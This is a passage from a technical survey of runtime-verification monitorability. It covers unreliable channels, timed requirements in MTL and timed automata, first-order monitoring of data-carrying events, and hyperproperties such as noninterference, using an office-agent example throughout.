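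*What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) studies four kinds of change to a finite prefix: the channel may lose an event, alter it into another, duplicate it, or swap two neighbouring events. The monitor has no information about which changes occurred. A requirement is *immune* to a kind of change if the monitor's output on the changed prefix is always the same as on the original. A requirement is monitorable over the channel if it is immune to the changes the channel can make and passes whichever ordinary test of monitorability the engineer has chosen.

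Requiring immunity to lost events is too strict. If the event that would bring the first conclusive verdict is lost, the monitor's output at that point is still "inconclusive". So apart from the trivial requirements that every run meets or every run breaks, only requirements that never get a conclusive verdict are immune to loss.

Kauffman and colleagues therefore also define a weaker condition. A verdict is *trustworthy* if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the changed prefix, it is correct for the original. "Satisfied" is trustworthy for R2 because if the monitor receives s, the agent did close its task, however many other events the channel lost.

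| | Duplicated events | Swapped neighbours | Lost events | Altered events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R5 | immune | verdicts may be wrong | verdicts may be wrong | verdicts may be wrong |
| R2, R3, R6 | immune | immune | verdicts are right, but may not come | verdicts may be wrong |
| R4 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

Kauffman and colleagues show that formulas without the "next" operator are immune to duplication, and none of the six requirements uses that operator. "At least two replies" is not immune, because one reply delivered twice would satisfy it. Altered events are the worst case, since enough alterations can turn any prefix into any other prefix of the same length.

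According to the paper, when events can be lost, "violated" is trustworthy only for requirements where inserting events into a violating run never repairs it. R3 (no leak, and the task is eventually closed) is a counterexample. An idle run violates R3 and inserting s repairs it, yet "violated" is still trustworthy, because the monitor outputs it only after receiving a leak. The condition should require only that inserting events into a bad prefix leaves it bad.

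### Checking immunity

Kauffman and colleagues prove that a requirement immune to one change of a given kind is immune to any number of such changes. A prefix with one change is itself a prefix the system could have produced, so a further change affects it no more than the first did.

It is therefore enough to test single changes, which is simple with the smallest monitor. The test runs the monitor from each of its states on a short sequence and on the changed version, then compares the states it reaches. For lost events, the test compares one event with none; for duplicates, one event with the same event twice; and for swaps, two events in both orders. The requirement is immune if the two states are always the same.

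From the waiting state, R1's monitor reaches "satisfied" after a followed by p but "violated" after p followed by a, so R1 is not immune to swaps. It is not immune to loss either, because the event a leads to "satisfied", but if a is lost, the monitor stays in the waiting state. Duplicating an event never changes the state the monitor ends in, so R1 is immune to duplication.

An earlier conference paper, *Monitorability Over Unreliable Channels*, introduced the algorithm, which does not need the smallest monitor. The algorithm records which states would have to be equivalent if the requirement were immune, follows the consequences through all later events, and reports failure if two states that would have to be equivalent give different outputs. For a fixed kind of change, its running time is close to linear in the number of states. Engineers can also define their own changes, such as the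 losses in a protocol that delivers all high-priority messages but may lose others.

Kauffman and colleagues applied their classification to the specification patterns from Dwyer's survey, considering only the 78.9 per cent of requirements that apply to the whole run. By their count, 37.2 per cent of these concern whether something happens at all, and are immune to both duplication and swaps. They put precedence requirements such as R1 at 56.8 per cent and response requirements such as R4 at 5.9 per cent. The last two figures appear to be exchanged, since response was the most common pattern in the survey. An exchange would also fit the large share of patterns on which Bauer and colleagues' monitors never gave a verdict. If the figures are exchanged, more than half of these requirements are immune to every change only because no monitor can judge them.

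### A payment whose approval may be missing

Suppose the channel may lose approvals but delivers every other event in order. If the monitor receives an approval before any payment, R1 holds, because the channel cannot have removed an earlier payment. If it receives q p, the agent may have paid without approval, or it may have emitted q a p. No later event can distinguish these two runs, so the monitor can never determine whether the payment was approved.

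R1's monitor detects every violation over a perfect channel but can't confirm any over this one, and R1 passes only the weak test. A monitor that doesn't account for possible loss will still output "violated" after q p, sometimes falsely. If the channel may also lose payments, "satisfied" becomes unreliable too, because p a may arrive as a.

Numbering the events solves part of the problem. If the monitor receives q as event 1 and p as event 2, it can report a violation with certainty. If p is event 3, the missing event 2 may have been the approval, so the monitor has to wait for a second copy of it or give no verdict.

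Another remedy is to send events redundantly. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) relates a rule's sensitivity to loss to the distinction between irreplaceable and interchangeable events. Any approval before the first payment satisfies R1, so an agent that sends each approval three times gives the monitor three chances to receive one. The extra copies do no harm because R1 is immune to duplication. The paper also points out that a channel that only reorders events can change verdicts even when nothing has failed.

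A monitor can recover from reordered messages more easily than from lost ones, provided that the messages record the order of the events. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes monitors for distributed systems whose messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all. This takes considerable computation, and the prototype handled only hundreds of events per second with an expressive specification language and several thousand with simple propositions. If messages are lost for good, the monitor may only ever observe a finite part of an infinite run.

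### A logic for noisy monitoring

Ferguson and colleagues built the logic EDMon to compare definitions of monitorability. It also covers immunity and trustworthiness, which researchers had likewise defined in several apparently different ways.

The logic adds operators to LTL and evaluates each formula at a pair consisting of the finite part of the run observed so far and the infinite part still to come. D φ means that the observed part determines φ, so D ¬φ corresponds to the verdict "violated". The formula ⟨loss⟩ A means that A holds after at most one event disappears from the observed part, while the future stays the same. Similar operators describe altered, duplicated and swapped events. An engineer can join these operators, apply them one after another, repeat them or reverse them to describe a channel with several of these faults.

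The verdict "violated" is trustworthy for φ over a channel that loses events if the formula ⟨loss⟩ D ¬φ → D ¬φ holds at every such pair. The formula fails for R1 when the observed part is the sequence a p, because a p determines that R1 holds, but losing the approval leaves p, which determines a violation.

Ferguson and colleagues report that EDMon can express three of the dominant definitions of monitorability and reproduce central results about noisy channels. They do not give a complete set of axioms or analyse how hard it is to decide whether a formula holds. EDMon's grammar forbids placing D or the channel operators inside a temporal operator, so D X p is a formula but X D p is not. Bollig's definition of diagnosability places knowledge inside "always" and "eventually", so it cannot be written directly in EDMon.

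## Requirements with deadlines

A monitor can never detect a violation of R4 (every request is eventually answered), even when every event arrives intact and in order, because a reply could always come later. An engineer who writes R4 often wants something stronger, such as a reply within five minutes. With that limit in the requirement, a monitor can detect a violation once five minutes pass without a reply.

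### Adding time to traces and formulas

A *timed trace* is an infinite sequence of events, each paired with the time it occurred, such as (q, 10), (o, 12), (r, 14) and so on. The times never decrease, but two events may occur at the same time. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) extends LTL by attaching time intervals to the temporal operators. F[0,5] r means that a reply comes at most 5 time units from now, so R4 with a deadline becomes G(q → F[0,5] r), "every request is answered within 5 time units".

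Suppose a request arrives at time 10 and the next event is o at time 16. No later event can have a time of 15 or less, so no reply can meet the deadline and the prefix is bad. Any other event at time 16, including a late reply, would also make the prefix bad. An event at time 15 would not be enough, because a reply could still follow at time 15.

Work on requirements with deadlines starts from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's timed monitors. Their timed logic, TLTL, adds conditions to LTL on how long ago an event last occurred or how soon it will occur next, and the monitors use the usual three verdicts. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) object that this method produces a monitor for any timed formula without showing whether the formula is monitorable.

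### When time stops and when events stop

In theory, infinitely many events can occur in a finite stretch of time. After the request at time 10, let o occur at times 14, 14.5, 14.75 and so on, halving the gap each time, so that time never reaches 15. No reply comes, so the trace violates the requirement. But after each event a reply could still arrive in time, so the trace has no bad prefix.

Theorists usually exclude such traces by assuming that *time diverges*, meaning that the times in a trace eventually exceed every bound. Amara and colleagues point out that no real system can produce a trace that breaks this assumption. If time diverges, some event always occurs after the deadline of an unanswered request, so R4 with a deadline is a safety property.

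Time divergence can also determine the verdict before any event occurs. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper) discusses the requirement "nothing should be observed after an hour". A trace has infinitely many events, so if time diverges, some of them must come after the hour and every trace violates the requirement. A monitor that takes divergence into account outputs "violated" from the start, but one that doesn't outputs it only once an event occurs after the hour. The paper gets the right verdict by combining the automaton for the requirement with a small one that accepts exactly the traces in which time diverges. The small automaton can return to its accepting state only after at least one more time unit has passed.

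A real agent may also crash and emit nothing more, a case that infinite traces leave out. If the agent crashes after the request at time 10, the event at time 16 never comes, and a monitor that reacts only to events waits forever. In *Efficient Monitoring*, the verdict depends on the current time as well as the events so far. In one of its examples, an event b must occur within 30 time units of every event a. If a occurs at time 20 and nothing follows, the verdict changes from "inconclusive" to "violated" as soon as the clock passes 50. For the agent's request, the monitor could report a violation once the clock passes 15, if no reply is still in transit.

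Amara and colleagues' monitors track elapsed time but change their verdict only when an event arrives. An engineer can supply the missing events with a timer that emits a signal every time unit, as long as the timer keeps running when the agent crashes. The paper on efficient monitoring also adapts its algorithm to timestamps that are accurate only to a given precision. With such timestamps, a reply recorded just after the deadline may have been on time.

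### Timed automata

Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks that all run at the same speed. An arrow can have a condition on the clocks and can reset some of them to zero. The automaton for R4 with a deadline has the same states "clear" and "waiting" as the one for R4, with "clear" accepting, plus a state "failed" and one clock x:

- In "clear", a request resets x and leads to "waiting". Other events change nothing.
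- In "waiting", a reply leads back to "clear" if x is at most 5. Other events change nothing while x is at most 5.
- In "waiting", any event that arrives when x is above 5 leads to "failed", which the automaton never leaves.

One clock is enough because the oldest unanswered request has the earliest deadline, and a reply that meets this deadline also answers every other open request. One clock is not enough if a reply can also come too early, as in G(q → F[2,5] r). A reply at time 14 answers a request from time 10 but not one from time 13, so the monitor has to remember when each open request arrived. Amara and colleagues note that in general no fixed amount of memory is enough for such requirements unless the number of events per time unit is limited.

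This automaton is deterministic because the event and the clock always determine the next state. Nondeterministic timed automata can express more. For "some two requests arrive exactly 5 time units apart", a nondeterministic automaton can guess which request is the earlier of the pair and start a clock there, whereas a deterministic one would have to time every recent request. This extra expressive power makes it harder to determine whether a requirement is monitorable.

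### The classical test with time

Two groups studied this question in 2025. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) applies both readings of the classical test to requirements with deadlines, calling the every-prefix reading strong monitorability and the some-prefix reading weak monitorability. R4 with a deadline is strongly monitorable, because a request followed by an event 6 time units later always produces a violation.

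| Requirement given as | Strong and weak monitorability | Can a verdict come within n events? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic timed Muller automaton | decidable | decidable |
| Nondeterministic timed Büchi automaton | undecidable | decidable for "violated", undecidable for "satisfied" |

A Muller automaton has a list of sets of states and accepts a trace if the set of states the trace visits infinitely often is on the list. If the automaton is deterministic, replacing the list with all the sets not on it gives an automaton for the negated requirement, with the same states and clocks. This makes the test possible. The algorithm finds the combinations of state and clock values from which no trace is accepted, where the verdict is "violated", and those from which every trace is accepted, where it is "satisfied". There are infinitely many combinations, so the algorithm works with sets of them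 described by inequalities such as x ≤ 5. It then searches backwards, and the requirement fails the strong test if the automaton can reach a combination from which neither verdict is possible.

Strong monitorability is undecidable for nondeterministic timed automata. The proof reuses the construction that Diekert and colleagues used to show that the untimed problem is PSPACE-hard. It reduces from the question of whether an automaton accepts every finite word, which no algorithm can answer for timed automata.

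The same obstacle affects monitoring itself. To output "satisfied" before the first event, a monitor must determine that the automaton accepts every trace. Grosen and colleagues show that no program can compute the verdicts given only a nondeterministic automaton for the requirement. A program can compute them if it also has an automaton for the negation, and every formula in *metric interval temporal logic* has both automata. This logic is MTL without intervals that consist of a single point, such as "exactly 5 time units later". The paper leaves open whether strong monitorability is decidable when both automata are available.

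The paper gives no complexity bound for the deterministic case, but the problem is PSPACE-hard. Alur and Dill proved that deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete. Labelling each transition with its own event makes the automaton deterministic without changing which states it can reach. Suppose a requirement allows everything until the automaton reaches the given state, after which replies must recur forever. This requirement is strongly monitorable exactly when the automaton cannot reach that state. By contrast, the untimed test takes only polynomial time on a deterministic Büchi automaton.

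### How far away a verdict is

An operator cannot tell from the verdict "inconclusive" whether a conclusive verdict could be close. Grosen and colleagues therefore also ask whether some continuation of at most n events would lead to a conclusive verdict. For R4 with a deadline, a violation needs at least two more events if no request is open, and only one if a request is waiting. No continuation of any length leads to "satisfied". For deterministic automata, an algorithm can compute the smallest possible n.

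With a nondeterministic automaton, only "violated" remains decidable. For a fixed n, there are finitely many paths to check, and a formula about the timestamps can express that every path ends at a point from which no continuation is accepted. "Satisfied" is undecidable even for n = 0, because deciding it would again mean deciding whether the automaton accepts every trace.

The paper also measures how far away each verdict is in time. If a request arrived at time 10 and the clock now shows 12, "violated" is 3 time units away and "satisfied" is infinitely far away, so the monitor need not check the clock again before time 15. If both distances are infinite, the operator can switch the monitor off. These distances, too, are computable for deterministic automata.

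### Requiring every violation or every satisfaction

Amara and colleagues, who first published their results in 2025 and extended them in 2026, use a stricter definition. They call a requirement monitorable only if some sound monitor detects every violation or every satisfaction, which is the partially complete level of the untimed scale. Their logic, Tˡⁱⁿ, can record and compare the times of events and repeat a condition through recursion. It is strictly more expressive than TPTL, in which a formula can store the time of an event and refer to it later. TPTL is in turn strictly more expressive than MTL.

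A recursion in Tˡⁱⁿ either may repeat forever, as in "always", or must stop after finitely many repetitions, as in "eventually". The violation-monitorable part of the logic uses only the "always" form, and the satisfaction-monitorable part uses only the "eventually" form. If a time limit cuts off the recursion, the two forms mean the same thing, because time diverges, so the limit always passes. A formula in which every recursion has such a limit is therefore completely monitorable.

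The requirement "the task is closed within 100 time units", F[0,100] s, shows a difference from the untimed case. Every run gets a verdict, but no fixed number of events is enough to guarantee one, because the agent can emit any number of events in 100 time units.

Amara and colleagues prove that these parts are as large as possible. If a formula of Tˡⁱⁿ has a sound monitor that catches every violation, the violation-monitorable part contains an equivalent formula. The proof translates the monitor back into a formula of that part. The monitor catches every violation of both formulas and never reports a false one, so the same traces violate both. The result covers only monitors written in the paper's monitoring language. It also gives no algorithm for recognising monitorable formulas, since an engineer may not know that a formula outside the part is equivalent to one inside it.

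### Counting negations in MTL

For MTL, the paper derives a rule that needs only the text of the formula:

1. Write every temporal operator as an Until. F φ becomes "true U φ", G φ becomes "¬(true U ¬φ)", and X φ becomes "false U φ". (The last works because the paper's version of Until starts at the next event.)
2. Ignore every Until whose interval has a finite upper limit, and every one that stands for "next". The rest are *unconstrained*.
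3. Count the negations that each unconstrained Until lies under.

The formula is satisfaction-monitorable if every count is even and violation-monitorable if every count is odd. It is completely monitorable if no unconstrained Until remains.

| Requirement | Unconstrained Untils | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R2: F s | one, under no negation | satisfaction-monitorable |
| R2 with a deadline: F[0,100] s | none | completely monitorable |
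| R3 with a deadline: G¬e ∧ F[0,100] s | one, under one negation | violation-monitorable |
| R4: G(q → F r) | one under one negation, one under two | no result |
| R4 with a deadline: G(q → F[0,5] r) | one, under one negation | violation-monitorable |
| R6 with a deadline: G(q → F[0,5] r) ∧ G¬e | two, each under one negation | violation-monitorable |

A monitor for R3 or R6 catches only leaks unless the requirement has a deadline, in which case it also catches an agent that never closes its task or ignores a request.

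A formula may be monitorable even if the rule gives no result for it. For example, an engineer could write R1 (no payment before an approval) as G¬p ∨ (¬p U a). The rule gives no result for this formula because one Until lies under a negation and the other does not. The equivalent formula ¬(¬a U p) has a single Until under one negation, so the rule classifies it as violation-monitorable. Amara and colleagues do not claim that their rule finds every monitorable MTL formula.

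Some LTL equivalences fail once intervals are involved, so rewriting a formula takes care. The 2025 version of the paper used one of these, the rule for moving a negation inside an Until, and the extension corrects the error. For example, (q ∨ r) U[1,2] r requires a reply 1 to 2 time units after the first event, with only requests and replies before that reply. A trace that starts with o at time 0 and r at time 1 violates both this formula and the one that the LTL rule gives as its negation. The supposed negation requires either that no reply falls in the interval, or that some event other than a request or reply falls in it with no reply before that event.

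### A formula on which the definitions disagree

Amara and colleagues give a formula that passes the strong test of Grosen and colleagues but is not monitorable in their own sense. For the office agent it reads G(q → F[2,5](r ∧ F q)): every request gets a reply 2 to 5 time units later, and another request arrives at some point after that reply. The rule gives no result, since the outer G contributes an Until under one negation and the inner F q an Until under two. Since the rule can miss monitorable formulas, Amara and colleagues also check the formula directly:

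- A trace that contains only replies satisfies the formula. After any prefix of it, the agent could receive requests and never answer them, so no prefix is good.
- A trace that starts with (q, 1), (r, 4) and then contains only replies violates the formula, because no second request arrives. After any prefix of it, requests could start again and get their replies on time forever, so no prefix is bad.

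Therefore, no monitor can detect every satisfaction or every violation. The formula still passes the strong test, because after any prefix a request could arrive and the next event could come 10 time units later, which misses the deadline.

Under Amara and colleagues' definition, a monitor for a monitorable requirement is guaranteed to detect either every violation or every satisfaction. The definition also leads to a simple rule for MTL, a logic in which no algorithm can decide whether a formula is true of every trace. The rule is possible partly because the definition does not require a monitor to reach its verdict as soon as the events determine it.

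The definition of Grosen and colleagues counts requirements such as this one as monitorable, since their monitors would still report missed deadlines. For deterministic automata, it also comes with a decision procedure and estimates of how far away a verdict is. Amara and colleagues argue that undecidability would have made reasoning about monitorability in MTL impossible under this definition. That seems overstated, since undecidability rules out a general algorithm but not a proof about a particular formula. Amara and colleagues themselves prove by hand that their example passes the strong test.

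In this case the operator can have both advantages by splitting the requirement. The formula is equivalent to the conjunction of G(q → F[2,5] r) and "if any request arrives, requests recur forever". The part with the deadline is violation-monitorable and has the same bad prefixes as the whole formula, so its monitor reports everything a monitor for the whole formula could. No monitor can reach a verdict on the other part.

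## Requirements over data values

A stricter version of R1 would forbid payment to any account that nobody approved earlier. A monitor can't check this from the bare events a and p, because they don't identify the account. The events need to carry values, so that a(17) is an approval of account 17 and p(17) is a payment to it.

The agent had seven kinds of event before we included account numbers. With them it has infinitely many, at least in theory, because nothing limits the account numbers. Several of the earlier results relied on a finite list of events, and some of them fail when events carry data.

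### Writing R1 with account numbers

First-order temporal logic extends LTL with variables and with the quantifiers ∀x ("for every value x") and ∃x ("for some value x"). Its basic formulas are event names with arguments, such as p(x), and comparisons, such as x = y. A formula is true or false at a position of a trace under a *valuation*, which assigns a value to each variable. If the valuation assigns 17 to x, then p(x) is true at every position where p(17) occurs.

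The stricter R1 is G ∀x (p(x) → O a(x)), where O φ ("once") is true if φ is true now or was true at an earlier position. It is equivalent to ∀x (¬p(x) W a(x)), the old R1 with a quantifier in front. After a(17) p(17) p(23), the monitor outputs "violated", because nobody approved account 23.

This is still a safety property, so it passes the classical test. But the monitor can no longer output "satisfied", as it could for the old R1 after a single approval, because the next payment could go to a new account no matter how many accounts already have their approvals.

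Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, restrict the quantifiers to values in the current event. They developed their logic for checking Android apps, and their example is that an app must not text a number outside the user's contacts, written G ∀x:sms. contact(x). The variable x ranges over the numbers the app is texting at that moment, and contact(x) is a program that looks x up in the address book. Because of the restriction, the monitor evaluates formulas only on values it has received. The restriction also makes some policies impossible to write, such as one about all the numbers not in the address book.

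### One monitor per value

The form ∀x (¬p(x) W a(x)) suggests a simple method, which is to run the old three-state monitor once for each account. Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, developed this idea into a general technique called *parametric trace slicing*. A *binding* gives a value to each parameter. The slice for a binding contains the events whose values all match it, without their arguments. For the trace a(17) p(17) a(23) p(40) p(23), the slices are:

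| Account | Slice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | a p | satisfied |
| 23 | a p | satisfied |
| 40 | p | violated |

*A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) uses a definition in which a specification accepts a trace if every binding that the trace gives rise to passes, so one violated slice violates the whole requirement.

Slicing takes more care when an event names only some of the parameters. One of Roşu and Chen's examples uses Java iterators, which are objects that step through a collection's elements. A program must not use an iterator if the collection has changed since the iterator was created. Suppose a program creates iterators i₁ and i₂ over collection c₁, changes c₁, and then uses i₁. The change names only c₁, so it belongs to the slices for both (c₁, i₁) and (c₁, i₂). Only the first slice contains a violation, because the program never uses i₂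 after the change.

The slicing method works with any language for the property of a single slice, but it allows only universal quantifiers, all at the front. For example, suppose each payment needs an earlier approval from some manager who had already logged in. This rule requires some suitable manager for every account, but slicing by manager and account would require every manager in the log to have logged in and approved that account. Roşu and Chen accept this limitation partly to stay independent of any one specification language. They also argue that nested parameters are harder to understand and slower to monitor.

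A requirement can also fail the classical test even when each of its slices passes. For a single task, "the task is eventually closed" is R2, which passes. But "every task that appears in the log is eventually closed" fails, because after any finite log the agent could still close all its open tasks and never start another, or start one and abandon it. Quantifying over infinitely many values acts like an infinite conjunction, which need not preserve monitorability. The monitors for individual tasks are still useful, since they show an operator which tasks have closed.

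### How memory grows

With N possible accounts, the smallest monitor for the stricter R1 has 2ᴺ + 1 states, one for each set of approved accounts and one for "violated". That is the familiar three states for one account, 1,025 for ten, and more than a trillion for forty.

A program can store the set of approved accounts directly, at one bit per account, instead of building that machine. If there is no fixed list of accounts, the program stores the approved account numbers, which take 8 megabytes for a million accounts at 8 bytes each. This memory grows with the number of different approved accounts, not with payments or repeated approvals. Extra parameters multiply the number of slices, so a rule that relates 50 managers to 1,000 accounts can have 50,000.

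An LTL monitor's memory need not grow with the run, but Bauer, Küster and Vegliach point out that when events carry data, any monitor's memory may have to grow. In their example, one event contains p(1) and p(2), and the next contains p(3), p(4) and p(5). The monitor has to keep each of these five values until a matching s arrives, or forever if none does. When the paper appeared, they had not investigated whether an algorithm can recognise the formulas that force such growth.

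Changing the requirement sometimes reduces how much the monitor must store. If the company issues 200 approvals a day and each expires after 30 days, the monitor holds at most about 6,000 approvals. Without expiry, it would hold up to 73,000 after a year. Tools can also discard monitors that no future event can affect, or store the sets of values more compactly.

### Why the tests become undecidable

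Bauer, Küster and Vegliach compared the difficulty of four questions with and without data. In their logic, one event can contain any finite set of actions.

| Question | LTL | First-order logic with data |
|---|---|---|
| Can any trace satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Does a given finite trace satisfy it? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Do all runs of a given finite model satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, solvable in EXPSPACE |
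| Is a given prefix good, or bad? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Satisfiability, the top row, is undecidable even for formulas about one event. An event can describe any finite structure by listing its objects and the relations between them. Bauer and colleagues turn a sentence of ordinary first-order logic into a formula that some trace satisfies exactly when the sentence is true in some finite structure. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether such a structure exists.

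The classical test is then undecidable too, which can be proved in much the same way as its PSPACE-hardness for LTL formulas. If ψ is one of these formulas and c is an event that does not occur in ψ, then ψ ∧ GF c passes the test exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable.

For the bottom row, the proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether some sequence of pairs from a given list of pairs of binary strings, with repeats allowed, spells the same string on both sides. A program can check a proposed solution, but no algorithm can determine for every list whether one exists. Under the requirement "the next event carries a solution for this list", the current prefix is already bad if the list has no solution, but no program can recognise this in every case.

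This rules out anticipation, which requires a verdict as soon as the prefix determines one, but a later verdict may still be possible. In the puzzle example, the monitor can wait one event and check the string. Similarly, for a requirement G α where α concerns only the past, a monitor can evaluate α after every event and catch every violating run, though perhaps later than an ideal monitor would.

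Bauer and colleagues built a monitor that is sound but sometimes late in this way. When a quantifier applies, the monitor starts a copy of itself for each value in the event and combines the copies' verdicts. Suppose that after each approval of an account, the next event must contain a payment to that account and to no other. If one event approves both accounts 17 and 23, no next event can satisfy both requirements. Each copy checks only its own requirement, which could still be met, so the monitor reports the violation one event late.

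### Fragments that keep a guarantee

In *Monitorability for the Modal Mu-Calculus over Systems with Data*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues looked for the requirements that remain monitorable. Like Tˡⁱⁿ, their logic has recursion that may repeat forever and recursion that must stop. Each event is a single value from an infinite set, and formulas can only test whether two values are equal.

| A formula may use | Guarantee |
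|---|---|
| ∀, ∃, "and", "or", no recursion | complete |
| ∃, "or", recursion that must stop | satisfaction-complete, and the monitor also reports every violation that any sound monitor could |
| ∃, "and", "or", recursion that must stop | satisfaction-complete |
| ∀, "and", "or", recursion that may repeat forever | violation-complete |
| ∀ with a guard, ∃, "and", "or", recursion that must stop | satisfaction-complete |

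If renaming the values never changes whether a run meets a requirement, the requirement is completely monitorable exactly when a formula without recursion expresses it. Such a formula depends on a fixed number of events. This equivalence fails when formulas can compare the size of numbers. One example is the requirement that a run starts with a whole number, counts strictly downwards and then writes an end mark. A run that starts at 5 gets a verdict by its seventh event, and one that starts at a million may need a million and two. Every run gets a verdict, but no fixed number of events is enough for all runs, as with F[0,100] s.

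The guard in the last row limits which values the monitor must check. Suppose a log lists approved accounts, a marker, the accounts to pay, and a second marker. The requirement is that every account to pay is also on the approved list. The second marker ends the list of values to check, so a program can confirm the requirement when it reaches that marker. The unguarded requirement that every possible account number appears in the log can never be confirmed, because a finite prefix contains only finitely many numbers.

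Aceto and colleagues prove that the two-list requirement cannot be expressed by the formulas in the third row, whose monitors can carry only a limited number of values past the first marker. They also prove that the guarded formulas cover every satisfaction-complete requirement that their logic can express without recursion that may repeat forever.

For the full logic, no algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfaction-complete. Aceto and colleagues show this with a formula that requires the run to be an exact record of a given program's computation. If the program halts, the complete record is a good prefix. If it runs forever, the one correct record has no good prefix. An algorithm that decided satisfaction-completeness would therefore solve the halting problem.

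They also construct a requirement that is satisfaction-complete, since every satisfying run has a good prefix, but no program can recognise all these prefixes without solving the halting problem. It requires that the run start by recording a given program's computation on some input, but never record a computation that halts. If the program never halts on that input, the opening record is already a good prefix. If it does halt, a satisfying run must depart from the correct record at some point, and the prefix up to that departure is good. This cannot happen in LTL, where a finite-state monitor is always enough.

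Determinism also matters more when requirements involve data. To confirm that some invoice number appears twice, a deterministic monitor has to store every number seen so far, while a nondeterministic one can guess the repeated number in advance and store only that. Aceto and colleagues found that deterministic monitors are strictly weaker than nondeterministic ones in this setting, which refutes a theorem in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

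### "Monitorable" as a property of formulas in a tool

MonPoly is a monitoring tool for metric first-order temporal logic, which adds the time intervals of MTL to first-order temporal logic. It treats a formula as a query and computes, for each position, the values that make the formula true. To find unapproved payments, an engineer can query p(x) ∧ ¬O a(x) and get a table of accounts.

In this setting, a formula is monitorable if the tool can compute these tables. Each table must be finite, and future operators must have a finite time limit. The formula ¬O a(x) is not monitorable because its table would have to list every account that nobody has approved, and there are infinitely many. Adding p(x) as a conjunct makes the table finite.

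The idea comes from database research. As Bauer and colleagues recount, Jan Chomicki's 1995 monitor required *domain independent* policies, which concern only known values. Whether a policy has this property is undecidable, so tools typically check the formula's form instead and may reject a formula whose answers would be finite. David Basin and colleagues later added future operators with time limits. They also showed that automata can represent some infinite tables, so answers need not be finite in those cases.

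R2 (the task is eventually closed) is monitorable in the classical sense, because the closing event confirms it, but not in the tool's sense, because its formula, F s, has no time limit. The bounded version, F[0,100] s, is monitorable in both senses.

Conversely, the tool can list the requests that are still unanswered at each step. That query is monitorable in the tool's sense, while R4 (every request is eventually answered) fails the classical test. But if an engineer uses the tool to check that a formula without free variables holds at every position, that requirement is always a safety property. Any violation can be detected once the time limits have passed, so the requirement also passes the classical test.

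In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) use MonPoly for rules such as "no launch without a recent clearance for the same mission". They also require that a confidential record cannot reach a forbidden host through any chain of open channels. First-order temporal logic cannot express this requirement in general, because a formula can follow only a fixed number of links, while channels can open during the run and the chain may have any length.

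## Requirements that compare several runs

Every requirement so far applies to one run at a time, even when its events carry data, but many secrecy requirements compare several runs. Suppose the office agent answers customers' questions and sometimes reads a confidential file before it replies. If its replies come one step later whenever it has read the file, a customer who notices the delay learns something about the file. No single run shows the problem, because a late reply would be harmless if every reply were equally late.

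*Noninterference* rules this out by requiring that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. Goguen and Meseguer formulated a version of it in 1982 (Finkbeiner, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, 2025). In 2008, Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for requirements that relate several runs. A property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system meets a hyperproperty if the set of all its traces is one of those sets.

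### Formulas over several runs

HyperLTL, a logic from 2014, puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula. The quantifier ∀π means "for every run π of the system", and ∃π means "for some run π". The LTL formula is evaluated on all the chosen runs in step.

For the agent, let *in* be true at a step when the customer asks a question, *secret* when the agent reads the confidential file, and *out* when the customer receives a reply. Then in(π) means that *in* is true in run π at the current step. *Observational determinism* is a strict form of noninterference:

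∀π ∀π′ ((in(π) ↔ in(π′)) → G(out(π) ↔ out(π′)))

It says that if two runs begin with the same public input, replies must come at the same steps in both. This is too strict for an agent whose speed varies by chance. A more lenient form, *noninference*, requires only that every run look like one in which the agent never read the file:

∀π ∃π′ G(¬secret(π′) ∧ (in(π) ↔ in(π′)) ∧ (out(π) ↔ out(π′)))

For every run there must be another with the same questions and replies in which the agent doesn't access the file, so a customer can never be sure that the agent read it. Formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ in this way have a *quantifier alternation* and are much harder to monitor.

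### What a finite set of runs can settle

An observation is now a finite set of finite runs. It can grow when an existing run continues or a new run begins. A set of runs *extends* an observation if every run in the observation is a prefix of some run in the set. An observation is bad if every set of infinite runs that extends it violates the requirement, and good if every such set satisfies it. The requirement is monitorable if every observation has a finite extension that is good or bad. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) credits this definition to *Runtime Verification of k-Safety Hyperproperties in HyperLTL* (Agrawal and Bonakdarpour, 2016).

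Suppose the monitor has observed two runs of the agent:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | in | out | |
| Run 2 | in | secret | out |

Both runs begin with a question, but the customer receives a reply at step 2 only in run 1. No later event or additional run can change this, so the pair is a bad observation for observational determinism. If both replies had come at step 2, the monitor still could not have output "satisfied", because a third run might reply at step 3. In general, a monitor can never output "satisfied" for a requirement that begins only with ∀ quantifiers, unless the requirement is trivially true.

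Whether observational determinism is monitorable depends on how it is formalized. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) lists three versions. One requires public outputs to agree forever if public inputs agree forever. No finite observation can establish a violation of this version, because any two runs could still receive different inputs later, which would excuse the difference in their outputs. Another requires outputs to agree until inputs differ, and the two runs above violate it at step 2. If runs end and the monitor can detect the end, the first version also becomes monitorable, because the inputs of a finished run can no longer change.

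### One bad set is enough

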